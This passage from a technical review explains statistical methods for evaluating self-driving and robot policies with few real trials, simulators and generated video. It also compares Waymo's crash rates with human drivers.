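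There is some evidence that a sampler trained for one driving model can work on another. When Feng and colleagues tested a second model in traffic trained for the first, they got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than in ordinary traffic. But they tried only two models, and a modest technical change can alter which tasks a policy fails. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, shrank a policy for a small simulated robot car to fit on a cheaper computer. Removing most of its network made it fail all five driving tasks, and retraining it to imitate the original restored all five. Storing its numbers less precisely then made it fail tasks that required stopping and resuming. Its individual actions could stay close to the original's even when its driving got worse, so a developer who compared only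 the actions might have seen no reason to replace a sampler trained for the original.

In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) reduce the effect of such a mismatch after the tests have been run. They build the sampler from several models of how a car might drive. From each weighted result, they subtract a quantity that has a known average and tends to rise and fall with the result. This removes part of the random variation without biasing the estimate. In simulated overtaking, their method needed about a tenth as many tests as the 2021 method. The correction uses only the tests that were run, so it can't reveal a kind of failure that the sampler never produced.

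## Robot trials in the laboratory and in generated video

Robot developers have less need of such samplers, because most robot policies still fail often enough for people to count the failures directly, and dropping a cup in a laboratory endangers nobody. The main obstacle to testing is labour. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GigaWorld-1* that testing OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials, or about two and a half minutes per trial. Each time, someone has to put the objects back, watch the robot and record the result. Researchers therefore tend to run few trials of each policy and have begun to replace some of them with trials in video generated by a world model.

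### How little 20 trials show

If a robot puts a cup on a shelf in 18 of 20 trials, its observed success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A policy with a true success rate of 68% would still succeed 18 or more times in about 1 of every 40 such sets of trials, and one with a true rate of 99% would succeed 18 or fewer times about as often.

The interval narrows slowly as the number of trials grows:

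| Trials | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

Comparing two policies is harder still. A second policy that succeeds in 14 out of 20 trials looks 20 percentage points worse than the first, but two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 90% and 80%, a team needs about 200 trials of each policy, or roughly 17 hours of work for one task.

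### Comparing two policies fairly

Besides small samples, robot trials can suffer from operator bias. An operator who wants the new policy to do better may place a cup where it is easier to grasp, or give up sooner when the old policy is struggling. The Toyota Research Institute guarded against this in its 2025 study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, which compared policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. The operators did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order so that a gripper pad wearing out during the day would affect them all equally. The institute ran about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

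A team may also check the results early and stop when one policy is ahead. If it applies the usual 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference between two equally good policies about 19% of the time. Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test that lets the team check after every trial while keeping the risk of a false positive at or below a chosen level. The team can then stop after a few trials if one policy is much better, and run more if the two are close. The test needed up to about a third fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

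A single laboratory also has a limited range of furniture, objects and lighting. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) divided the work among seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator picks a task and a scene, runs two policies without knowing which is which, and reports which did better. The team ranked seven policies using more than 600 such comparisons. Both policies attempt the same task in the same scene, so a difficult task doesn't count against either of them. However, a ranking based on preferences doesn't measure how often a policy succeeds, and the tasks that evaluators choose may not match the operating domain of any particular robot.

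### High scores on familiar scenes

Variety matters because a policy can do very well on a fixed set of scenes without having learned the task. Leading policies score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks that many researchers use to test robot policies. Two studies from 2025 changed the scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* varied the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and policies that had scored above 90% fell to zero in some settings. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the target object was replaced with an irrelevant one. In *LIBERO-Plus*, modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position of the arm, cut success from 95% to below 30%.

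More trials on the standard scenes would not have revealed this. A policy that succeeds in 475 out of 500 trials has a 95% interval of about 93% to 97%, but that interval applies only to the scenes in the test. The lower scores don't estimate success in a real kitchen either, because nobody has measured how often each change occurs there. These results support Kolhar's advice that testers of robots trained by imitation should deliberately include conditions the demonstrations didn't cover.

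### A trial inside a world model

Building hundreds of varied scenes on a real table takes a lot of time, and some of them would be dangerous. With a world model, a tester can start from a photograph instead. A trial goes as follows:

1. The robot's cameras photograph the table, and the tester gives an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl".
2. The policy receives the images and the instruction and plans its movements for the next second or so.
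3. The world model receives the images and the planned movements, and generates the images that the cameras would record during that time.
4. The policy receives the generated images and plans its next movements. This repeats until the time runs out.
5. A person, or an AI model that can interpret images, watches the video and decides whether the banana ended up in the bowl.

This closed-loop test relies more heavily on the generated video than AlpaSim does, because no separate program tracks the banana's position. If the gripper misses the banana but the world model still draws it rising with the gripper, the policy continues as if the grasp had succeeded, and the judge sees a successful trial.

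### Google DeepMind's Veo study

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind checked this method against more than 1,600 real trials. They further trained Veo 2, a general text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The resulting world model generates video of the robot moving through a given sequence of positions, seen from four cameras at once.

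The team tested eight versions, or checkpoints, of a Gemini Robotics policy that controls a two-armed robot. The five tasks included putting grapes into a compartment of a box and a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The team varied the scenes and the wording to make 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors, and some were in Spanish. Each generated trial lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

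The generated trials ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and the predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones but were lower. One likely reason is that the world model simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. A developer could use these trials to choose a checkpoint, but would overestimate how often it fails.

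The researchers then tested five of the checkpoints on edited scenes. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as background, a small soft toy as a distraction, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. An image model edited the photograph from the overhead camera, and a second version of Veo generated matching views for the other three cameras. To check the predictions, the researchers also built each edited scene on a real table as closely as they could.

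For the best checkpoint, the generated trials correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is based on only four conditions, and four unrelated pairs of numbers would correlate at least this strongly about 14% of the time. The predictions also distinguished between checkpoints when the background changed or a toy was present. Every checkpoint did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

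The videos also helped diagnose failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best checkpoint reached for a banana instead. Many of its failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind, which suggests it needed more training on following instructions.

For the safety tests, the team generated scenes in which the danger depended on how the robot moved. A language model discarded any scene whose danger was obvious from the instruction or the image alone, since a separate filter could reject those requests without a trial. In one remaining scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the robot touched the hand when instructed, "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

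This is good evidence that generated video can help testers find real dangers. But Choromanski and colleagues present only examples, so their results do not show how many predicted dangers were false alarms or how many real dangers the simulator missed.

### Measuring a wrong ranking

To measure how badly a simulator misorders policies, the team used the mean maximum rank violation. For two policies with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the violation is

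|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

The tester finds the largest violation for each policy and averages them. In the earlier example, the three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the order of only the second and third policies, whose real success rates differ by five points. The largest violations are therefore 0, 0.05 and 0.05, and the average is 0.033.

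If the simulated rates had been 30%, 50% and 35%, the simulator would have ranked the best policy last. The largest violations for the three policies would have been 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, averaging 0.233. The measure thus penalises a simulator much more for a mistake that would lead the developer to reject a good policy than for confusing two policies of similar quality.

The score can also mislead when policies perform similarly, because it can never exceed the gap between the best and the worst policy. If all the policies lie within five points of one another, a simulator that reverses their entire order still scores 0.05 or less, which looks excellent. Like the correlation, the measure ignores a constant offset, so it would not have shown that the Veo simulator predicted too few successes.

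### Successes that never happened

Several world models from 2026 had the opposite fault and generated videos of robots succeeding at tasks they would have failed in reality. Most robot recordings come from people demonstrating a task correctly, so the training data contains many examples of a gripper closing and lifting an object, and few of it closing and leaving the object behind. The model in the driving example made the same kind of error when it showed a stationary lorry driving off.

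Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, found that such "hallucinated success" was the most common error of models trained on human demonstrations. To reduce it, they trained a model on recordings of a robot playing. An AI model generated tasks from images of the table, and a robot policy tried them, often clumsily, for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. The recordings include slips, collisions and missed grasps. With six hours of data each, the model trained on robot play predicted successful actions about as well as the one trained on demonstrations, and predicted missed grasps noticeably better.

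The team then compared 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 generated trials of each, using a model trained on more of this data. The correlation between real and generated success rates was 0.88. With so few trials, even a perfect simulator would fall short of 1, and would reach about 0.93 if the policies' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The result is therefore close to the highest correlation to be expected from this experiment, although with only 18 policies the 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95.

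When a world model wrongly shows a robot succeeding, the error does more harm if developers also train a policy inside the model. Yin and colleagues found that a policy trained in the model built from demonstrations could learn to exploit failures that the model wrongly showed as successes, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training in PlayWorld raised success rates on the real robot by up to 65%.

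In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) added failures from an ordinary physics simulator to the model's training data. They replayed successful grasps with the arm shifted slightly to one side and kept the runs in which it failed to lift the object. They also trained the model to predict the positions of the robot's joints, which many policies need as input along with images. Without this prediction, a tester has to assume that the arm went exactly where the policy told it to go.

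In closed-loop trials of three policies on four tasks, ProWorld's success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. The straight line that best fits the results is

generated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points.

On this line, a policy that succeeds in 10% of real trials has an estimated success rate of about 19%, and one that succeeds in 90% has an estimated rate of about 84%. Before the researchers added the simulated failures, the estimate for the weaker policy would have been 26%. The added data brought the estimates for weak policies much closer to their real success rates but raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, so the correlation alone would not reveal most of the improvement.

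In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such errors directly. They altered recorded robot movements in 160 test cases, for example to make a grasp miss, and had three people check each generated video for implausible interactions. The table shows the share of videos with such errors alongside image quality on unaltered movements, measured as similarity to the real video in decibels.

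| World model | Similarity to real video (higher is better) | Videos with interaction errors |
|---|---|---|
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.2 | 48% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 54% |
| DreamDojo | 19.3 | 16% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue, before extra training | 22.7 | 48% |
| DreamTrue, after extra training | 23.1 | 6% |

Before its extra training, DreamTrue produced better images than any of the other developers' models but made interaction errors in about half of its videos. Li and colleagues then trained a second AI model on human descriptions of defects and used that model's scores to train DreamTrue further. The final version led GE-Sim 2.0 by only two videos out of 160. These figures are rates of visible errors and do not show how far off any model's estimate of a policy's success would be.

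Cameras alone cannot always show whether a gripper is holding an object firmly. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a world model that generates touch-sensor readings as well as video. They trained it to match the real success or failure of each recording. On four tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap, this outcome training raised the average correlation with real success from 0.60 to 0.89. The comparison doesn't show how much the touch readings contributed.

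### Replaying the policy's actions

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the highest correlation with real success in this group, 0.983, in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, using a world model called HF-WM. They chose six policies from RoboArena and used 90 sessions in which all six had attempted the same task. The tasks varied widely in difficulty: only one policy uncovered a wooden block, while five put food on a plate. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The predicted success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The rank violation was 0.002, because the simulator predicted a tie between two policies that differed by one success in 90 trials.

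These figures are impressive, but they appear to come from an open-loop test. HF-WM generates the rest of the video from the first image and "the corresponding policy action sequence", so the policy seems never to react to a generated image. If the actions come from the real sessions, as this description suggests, they contain clues about what happened. A robot that misses a block may go back and try again, and this movement gives the world model evidence that the first attempt failed. In a closed-loop trial, if the world model wrongly generated a successful grasp, the policy would instead carry on as if the robot were holding the block.

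The experiment is a useful test of whether a world model can predict the result of known movements. But the method needs the actions from a real trial, so a developer would have to run that trial first and would save no work on a new policy. With only six policies, the 95% interval for the correlation is also wide, from about 0.85 to nearly 1.

### Cheaper video and a reversed ranking

Most of these world models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Using fewer steps reduces the computation needed for a trial, but Scardecchia and Yang (October 2026) showed in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* that it can also change which policy scores best.

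Researchers ran three robot policies, OpenVLA, Octo and RT-1-X, on 17 tasks inside several world models. With ten steps per image, results from a model trained in the standard way had a correlation of 0.51 with real success across the 51 combinations of policy and task. With two steps, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the model no longer ranked the policies correctly, placing Octo above OpenVLA. The correlation across tasks for each policy separately changed much less, so the two-step video could still help to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

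The researchers prevented this reversal by changing how the model compresses images. The standard method trains a network to compress images so that it can reconstruct them accurately. The researchers also trained the network to make the compressed images easier to predict from one moment to the next. One version of the world model then had a correlation of 0.62 with ten steps and 0.67 with two. They trained each model only once for this comparison, so part of the difference could be luck. Even so, a developer who speeds up a simulator should check it against real trials again afterwards.

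The automatic judge is another source of error. Scardecchia and Yang used Claude Opus 5.5 and checked it on 48 recordings of real robots. It recognised all 24 successes but also accepted six of the 24 failures. If it made the same mistakes on generated video, a policy with a true success rate s would receive a score of

s + 0.25 × (1 − s).

A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would then score about 33%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 85%. Even with a perfect world model, the judge would inflate both scores and shrink the difference between them from 70 points to about 52. Six errors in 24 is compatible with a true error rate from 10% to 47%.

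### The wider comparison

The correlations reported for these world models are not directly comparable:

| World model | What each data point represents | Data points | Correlation | Does the policy react to the video? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | One policy | 18 | 0.88 | Yes |
| ProWorld | One policy on one task | 12 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Physical Canvas | One batch of trials | 9 for each of 4 tasks | 0.89 (average) | Yes |
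| HF-WM | One policy | 6 | 0.98 | Apparently not |
| Standard model of Scardecchia and Yang, ten steps | One policy on one task | 51 | 0.51 | Yes |

The studies differ in their robots, their tasks and what each data point represents. When each point is one policy on one task, a simulator's results can correlate highly with real results largely because it predicts which tasks are hard, even if it is little help in choosing between policies.

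Ma and colleagues, of the company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, compared many world models under the same conditions. Their benchmark has eight tasks and 2,989 recordings. About half the recordings come from people operating the robot remotely and half from robot policies, whose runs include failures. The study covers seven video world models and four ways of giving the model the robot's actions. The researchers also collected 324,000 generated segments from models entered in a public competition, equivalent to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete trials of 20 to 30 segments each.

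Three people scored each generated trial against the real one. A trial got 3 points for the right outcome with realistic video, 2 for the right outcome with flawed video, 1 for the wrong outcome with realistic video, and 0 for the wrong outcome with flawed video. The researchers concluded that a model's ability to keep following the robot's actions over a long trial matters more for evaluation than realism in the first few seconds. This agrees with the results for DreamTrue, and with Oefinger's finding that the driving model with the better-looking video followed commands less well.

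GigaWorld-1, a world model based on these findings, improved on strong existing models by 14.9% on the study's main measure of agreement with real trials. The scores need careful interpretation, however, because a model that always predicts the wrong outcome in high-quality video averages 1 point, the same as a model that gets half the outcomes right in flawed video and fails completely on the rest. Reporting the share of correct outcomes separately would give developers more information.

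### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose a laboratory compares four robot policies in reality and in a simulator, and also knows how often each one injures someone's hand:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real injuries per 1,000 trials | Simulated injuries per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 72% | 54% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 92% | 69% | 5 | 0 |

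The correlation between real and simulated success is exactly 1 and the rank violation is 0, yet policy D fails in 31% of simulated trials and only 8% of real ones. To correct the simulated rate, researchers need to know the size and direction of the simulator's error. Both vary between simulators: Veo predicted too few successes, while ProWorld predicted too many for weak policies. Methods such as SureSim estimate the error from a limited number of paired real and simulated trials.

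The simulator also never generates injuries, but this doesn't affect the correlation, because a crushed finger and a dropped cup count the same in a success rate. A developer who chose the policy with the highest success rate would pick D, the most dangerous of the four.

A short test would probably miss the danger even in an accurate simulator, because 50 trials of policy D would have only a 22% chance of including an injury. Running thousands of generated trials is practical, and 3,000 without an injury would support an upper limit of one injury per 1,000 trials, but only if the world model generates injuries at least as often as they really happen. Checking that requires real trials with harmful contact, which a laboratory can run safely on an artificial hand fitted with a force sensor. If policy D pressed too hard five times per 1,000 trials, measuring that rate to within 20% would take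 about 19,000 real trials, or about 800 hours at two and a half minutes each.

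## Correcting simulated results with a few real tests

A few dozen real trials are often enough to measure the error in a simulator's success rate for a policy, though too few to measure how often a rare injury occurs. The tester runs some situations both in reality and in simulation, calculates the simulator's average error on these pairs, and uses that error to correct a much larger set of simulated results.

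### Adding the average error back

Let Y be the real score in a situation and S the simulated score in the same situation. With n pairs and N further simulations, the estimate of the average real score is

(mean of S over the N simulations) + (mean of Y − S over the n pairs).

Suppose a tester has 100 paired trials of a robot policy and a choice of two simulators:

| Outcome of the pair | Consistent simulator | Erratic simulator |
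|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 70 | 55 |
| Success only in reality | 10 | 25 |
| Success only in simulation | 0 | 15 |
| Failure in both | 20 | 5 |

With either simulator, the policy succeeds in 80 real trials and 70 simulated ones, so the average error is 10 percentage points. If the policy succeeds in 66% of 10,000 further simulations, the corrected estimate is 76%.

The two estimates are not equally precise, because the standard error is

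√(Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N).

The 100 real trials alone give 80%, plus or minus 8 points at 95% confidence. Adding the consistent simulator narrows the margin to 6 points, which would otherwise take about 170 real trials. Adding the erratic simulator widens it to 12 points, so the tester would do better to ignore that simulator. A constant error is easy to remove, but one that changes from scene to scene adds noise. Running more simulations doesn't remove that noise, because it reduces only the second term under the square root.

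*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents this correction as a general statistical method, with a machine-learning model's predictions in place of the simulations. For example, astronomers can classify a few galaxy images by hand and have a vision model classify the rest. The method gives valid confidence intervals however poor the predictions are, but better predictions make the intervals narrower.

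### SureSim's robot trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to robots and called the method SureSim. One of their policies had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know its average score with other objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. A real robot arm tried to pick up each object from five starting positions. Each attempt was scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. In simulation, the policy made 20 attempts near each position, which reduced the influence of luck on the simulated score.

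With 60 paired objects, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation. Adding this difference of 0.058 to 0.174, the average for 700 further simulated objects, gives a corrected estimate of about 0.23. SureSim's 90% confidence interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Without simulation, an interval this narrow would have required about 80 real objects, so SureSim reduced the number needed by about 25%. For π0, a general-purpose robot policy that the researchers had trained further on seven objects, the reduction was just over 20%.

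SureSim did not help when the researchers left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions. The policy's average real score was then 0.98, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was −0.05. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014. The erratic simulator had the same problem, which may be common for good policies because a simulator has to predict which few trials will go wrong.

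The correction can also reduce accuracy when there are too few simulations. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, wrote their own version of SureSim and tested it on a walking humanoid, using one simulator in place of reality. With 30 pairs and 20 further simulations, it was less accurate than a plain average of the 30 "real" results, but it became more accurate than that average with 3,200 further simulations. Mahboob and colleagues were proposing a rival method and did not tune SureSim extensively, but the standard error formula also predicts that 20 simulations would add a lot of noise.

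### Sim2Val and the part played by correlation

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used an older technique called control variates. A control variate is a measurement that is correlated with the one of interest and whose average is easier to find. Here it is the simulated score, multiplied by a weight β:

(mean of Y − βS over the n pairs) + β × (mean of S over the N simulations).

A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

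(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation between real and simulated scores. When N is very large, the number of real tests needed is proportional to 1 − ρ²:

| Correlation | Real tests saved with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 0.59 | 35% |
| 0.70 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 81% |
| 0.995 | 99% |

This correlation is across situations for a single policy, whereas most correlations reported for world models are across policies or tasks. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict poorly which scenes a particular policy will fail in.

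Adjusting the weight given to simulated results limits how much a poor simulator can worsen the estimate. In SureSim's failed case, the best weight would have been close to zero, making the estimate about as precise as one from the real trials alone. *PPI++* (2023) added a similar adjustment to prediction-powered inference. But testers have to estimate the weight from the pairs, and with few pairs they may get it wrong.

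Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested their method on recordings of an end-to-end policy driving a real car. For each of 138 drives through an intersection, they built a neural reconstruction of the scene. They replayed the first two seconds of the log and then let the same policy drive for eight seconds in simulation. The real and simulated values of one metric, the distance to the nearest other vehicle, had a correlation of 0.995.

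Adding 781 simulations to the 138 pairs reduced the variance of the estimated average distance by 83%. Without simulation, this precision would have required 807 real drives, almost six times the 138 used. Even a perfect simulator could not have given more precision than 919 real drives (138 + 781), so the result is close to the maximum for that number of simulations.

### Why the savings differ so much

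Sim2Val saved more than SureSim mainly because its simulated and real results were more highly correlated. Its driving simulations had an advantage because they started from recorded traffic. At an empty intersection, the distance to the nearest vehicle is large in both reality and simulation, almost regardless of how the policy drives. The correlation of 0.995 therefore probably reflects the traffic in each scene as well as how accurately the simulator predicts the policy's behaviour. Whether a gripper holds a toy can depend on friction and on differences of a few millimetres, which are harder to reproduce in simulation.

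Sim2Val helped very little when simulated and real results were weakly correlated. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network on 50 of the 200 pairs of simulated and real results to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but reduced the variance by only 6%, because they could not reuse those 50 pairs in the estimate. They equate the improvement to 38% more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the 50 training pairs, since the variances they report imply only about 6% more.

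The two methods also calculate their confidence intervals differently. SureSim's interval is valid for any number of tests, while Sim2Val's relies on a variance estimated from the pairs, which can be too low when there are few pairs. SureSim's guarantee makes its interval wider, which probably explains much of the gap between its predicted and actual savings. At a correlation of 0.70, the variance formula predicts that its 60 pairs and 700 simulations should save about 45% of the real tests, but the actual saving was about 25%.

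Badithela and colleagues checked this with artificial data whose true average they knew. In some settings, the control-variate intervals were narrower than SureSim's but contained the true average less often than they should have, and adding simulations made this worse. The figure of 807 drives is therefore an estimate of how much the variance fell, and the resulting interval may not be reliable.

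### X4Val: learning the prediction from other data

Testers sometimes cannot pair a real trial with a matching simulation, for instance because nobody measured exactly where the objects were. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the score from easily collected information, such as a camera image and the car's speed. The network can learn from data collected in simulation, in other countries or with earlier versions of the policy. Testers then apply it to many unscored situations from the intended conditions of use and correct its average error with a few real results.

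The correction works no matter how biased the network is, as long as the network's error is measured on real results it wasn't trained on. To avoid wasting data, the researchers split the real results into groups, train a network on all but one group, measure its error on the group left out, and repeat this for each group.

One experiment estimated the average planning error in Germany of a driving policy trained in the United States. Using American results and 86,848 unscored German scenes reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%, compared with averaging the German results alone. Another experiment used 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a policy to help evaluate a sixth. This reduced the variance by 38.4%, so 200 tests of the new version gave an estimate about as precise as 325 tests would have given without the earlier results. The method could help developers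 who update their software often, although the second experiment used closed-loop simulation in place of real driving.

The researchers also tested X4Val on a real robot stacking blocks. The network learned from 5,000 simulated trials of a different policy, then from 100 real trials of the policy under test. They also photographed 200 starting arrangements without running the robot. The method consistently reduced the variance, presumably because blocks placed far apart are hard to stack in both simulation and reality.

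### Pairs from the conditions of use

All three methods assume that the real tests and the additional situations come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose a simulator understates a robot's success with dry cups by 10 points and overstates it with wet cups by 20. A tester who compares real and simulated results only for dry cups will add 10 points to every simulated average. In a kitchen where half the cups are wet, the right correction is to subtract 5, so the estimate is 15 points too high, and the confidence interval does not account for this error.

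This assumption is hard to meet in practice. SureSim's additional objects came from a separate library of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed models, such as plates, that were unlike any of the real objects, and treated their 120 objects as approximating those a robot would encounter. Luo and colleagues note that driving data often over-represents interesting or safety-critical scenes, and suggest correcting for this with weights, as in importance sampling.

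### A failure missing from the pairs

The methods also estimate only averages. The distance to the nearest vehicle can average ten metres whether there were no collisions or several. *Sim2Val* describes measuring rare, extreme outcomes and testing known kinds of failure as critical but separate work, and *X4Val* leaves extreme outcomes to future research. Paired systems can also help testers find failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses control variates to estimate whether a system will fail in a particular scenario, which helps testers choose what to run next.

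Policy D from the earlier example injures someone's hand in five out of 1,000 real trials, but the simulator never generates an injury. In 60 paired trials, there is a 74% chance that no injury occurs. If none does, the average difference between the real and simulated results is zero. Adding that to the simulated rate of zero gives an estimated injury rate of zero, however many simulations the tester runs. The estimated variance is also zero, so an interval based on it would have no width, wrongly suggesting that the estimate has no error.

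An interval designed for small samples, like SureSim's, avoids this false certainty. But 60 real trials without an injury can only support an upper limit of about 5% on the injury rate, and a simulator that never generates injuries cannot lower it. If one trial did include an injury, the corrected estimate would rise to 1.7%, more than three times the true rate.

A simulator that does generate the failure helps only if it generates it in the right cases. Iyanda and Arief (2026), in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, show that for rare yes-or-no events, the largest possible reduction in variance is close to

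recall × precision.

Recall is the share of actual failures that the simulation predicts, and precision is the share of its predicted failures that actually happen. If both are 50%, the variance falls by at most 25%.

In a simulated power grid, intervals based on only about two observed failures were unreliable, and the correction could increase the variance. The intervals became reliable at about 20 failures. If the same number applied to road deaths, a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles to record 20 deaths.

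## Crash records and recalls of driverless fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers cause about three deaths over that distance, which is too few to compare death rates reliably, but the distance is long enough to compare injuries. Crash records show that the cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Recall filings from the same period show that the cars also repeated some dangerous mistakes after Waymo had tried to correct them.

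### Matching robotaxis with human drivers

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, including those that cause only minor damage. Human crash figures come mainly from police reports, which omit most minor collisions. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers on three outcomes that both sources record fairly well: a reported injury, an inflated airbag, and a serious injury or death. It includes crashes that other drivers caused, and injuries to anyone involved.

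The human figures cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo then weights them by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8 per million miles, but if the robotaxis drive 70% of their miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8.

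Waymo also corrects the human benchmark for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 raises the benchmark by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

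The human crash rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts every crash each of its cars is in. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes | 95% interval for the difference |
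|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 183 | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 80 | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 3 | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark, such as under-reporting that differs between cities. The serious-injury figure also depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate, but the rate would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

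Earlier peer-reviewed papers by Waymo employees found similar differences. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later one found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80% while the mileage has grown 38-fold and the software has changed many times.

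Waymo's mileage totals for early 2026 differ between announcements, from about 170 million to nearly 200 million, mainly because they run to different dates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas to the end of December 2025, and dates the 200-million milestone to February 2026. At Waymo's reported rate of four million miles a week, the fleet would drive the remaining 29 million in about seven weeks.

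### Independent checks and criticisms

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used federal crash reports, state police data and regional mileage. It covers nearly 50 million miles up to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind that people typically report to the police, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

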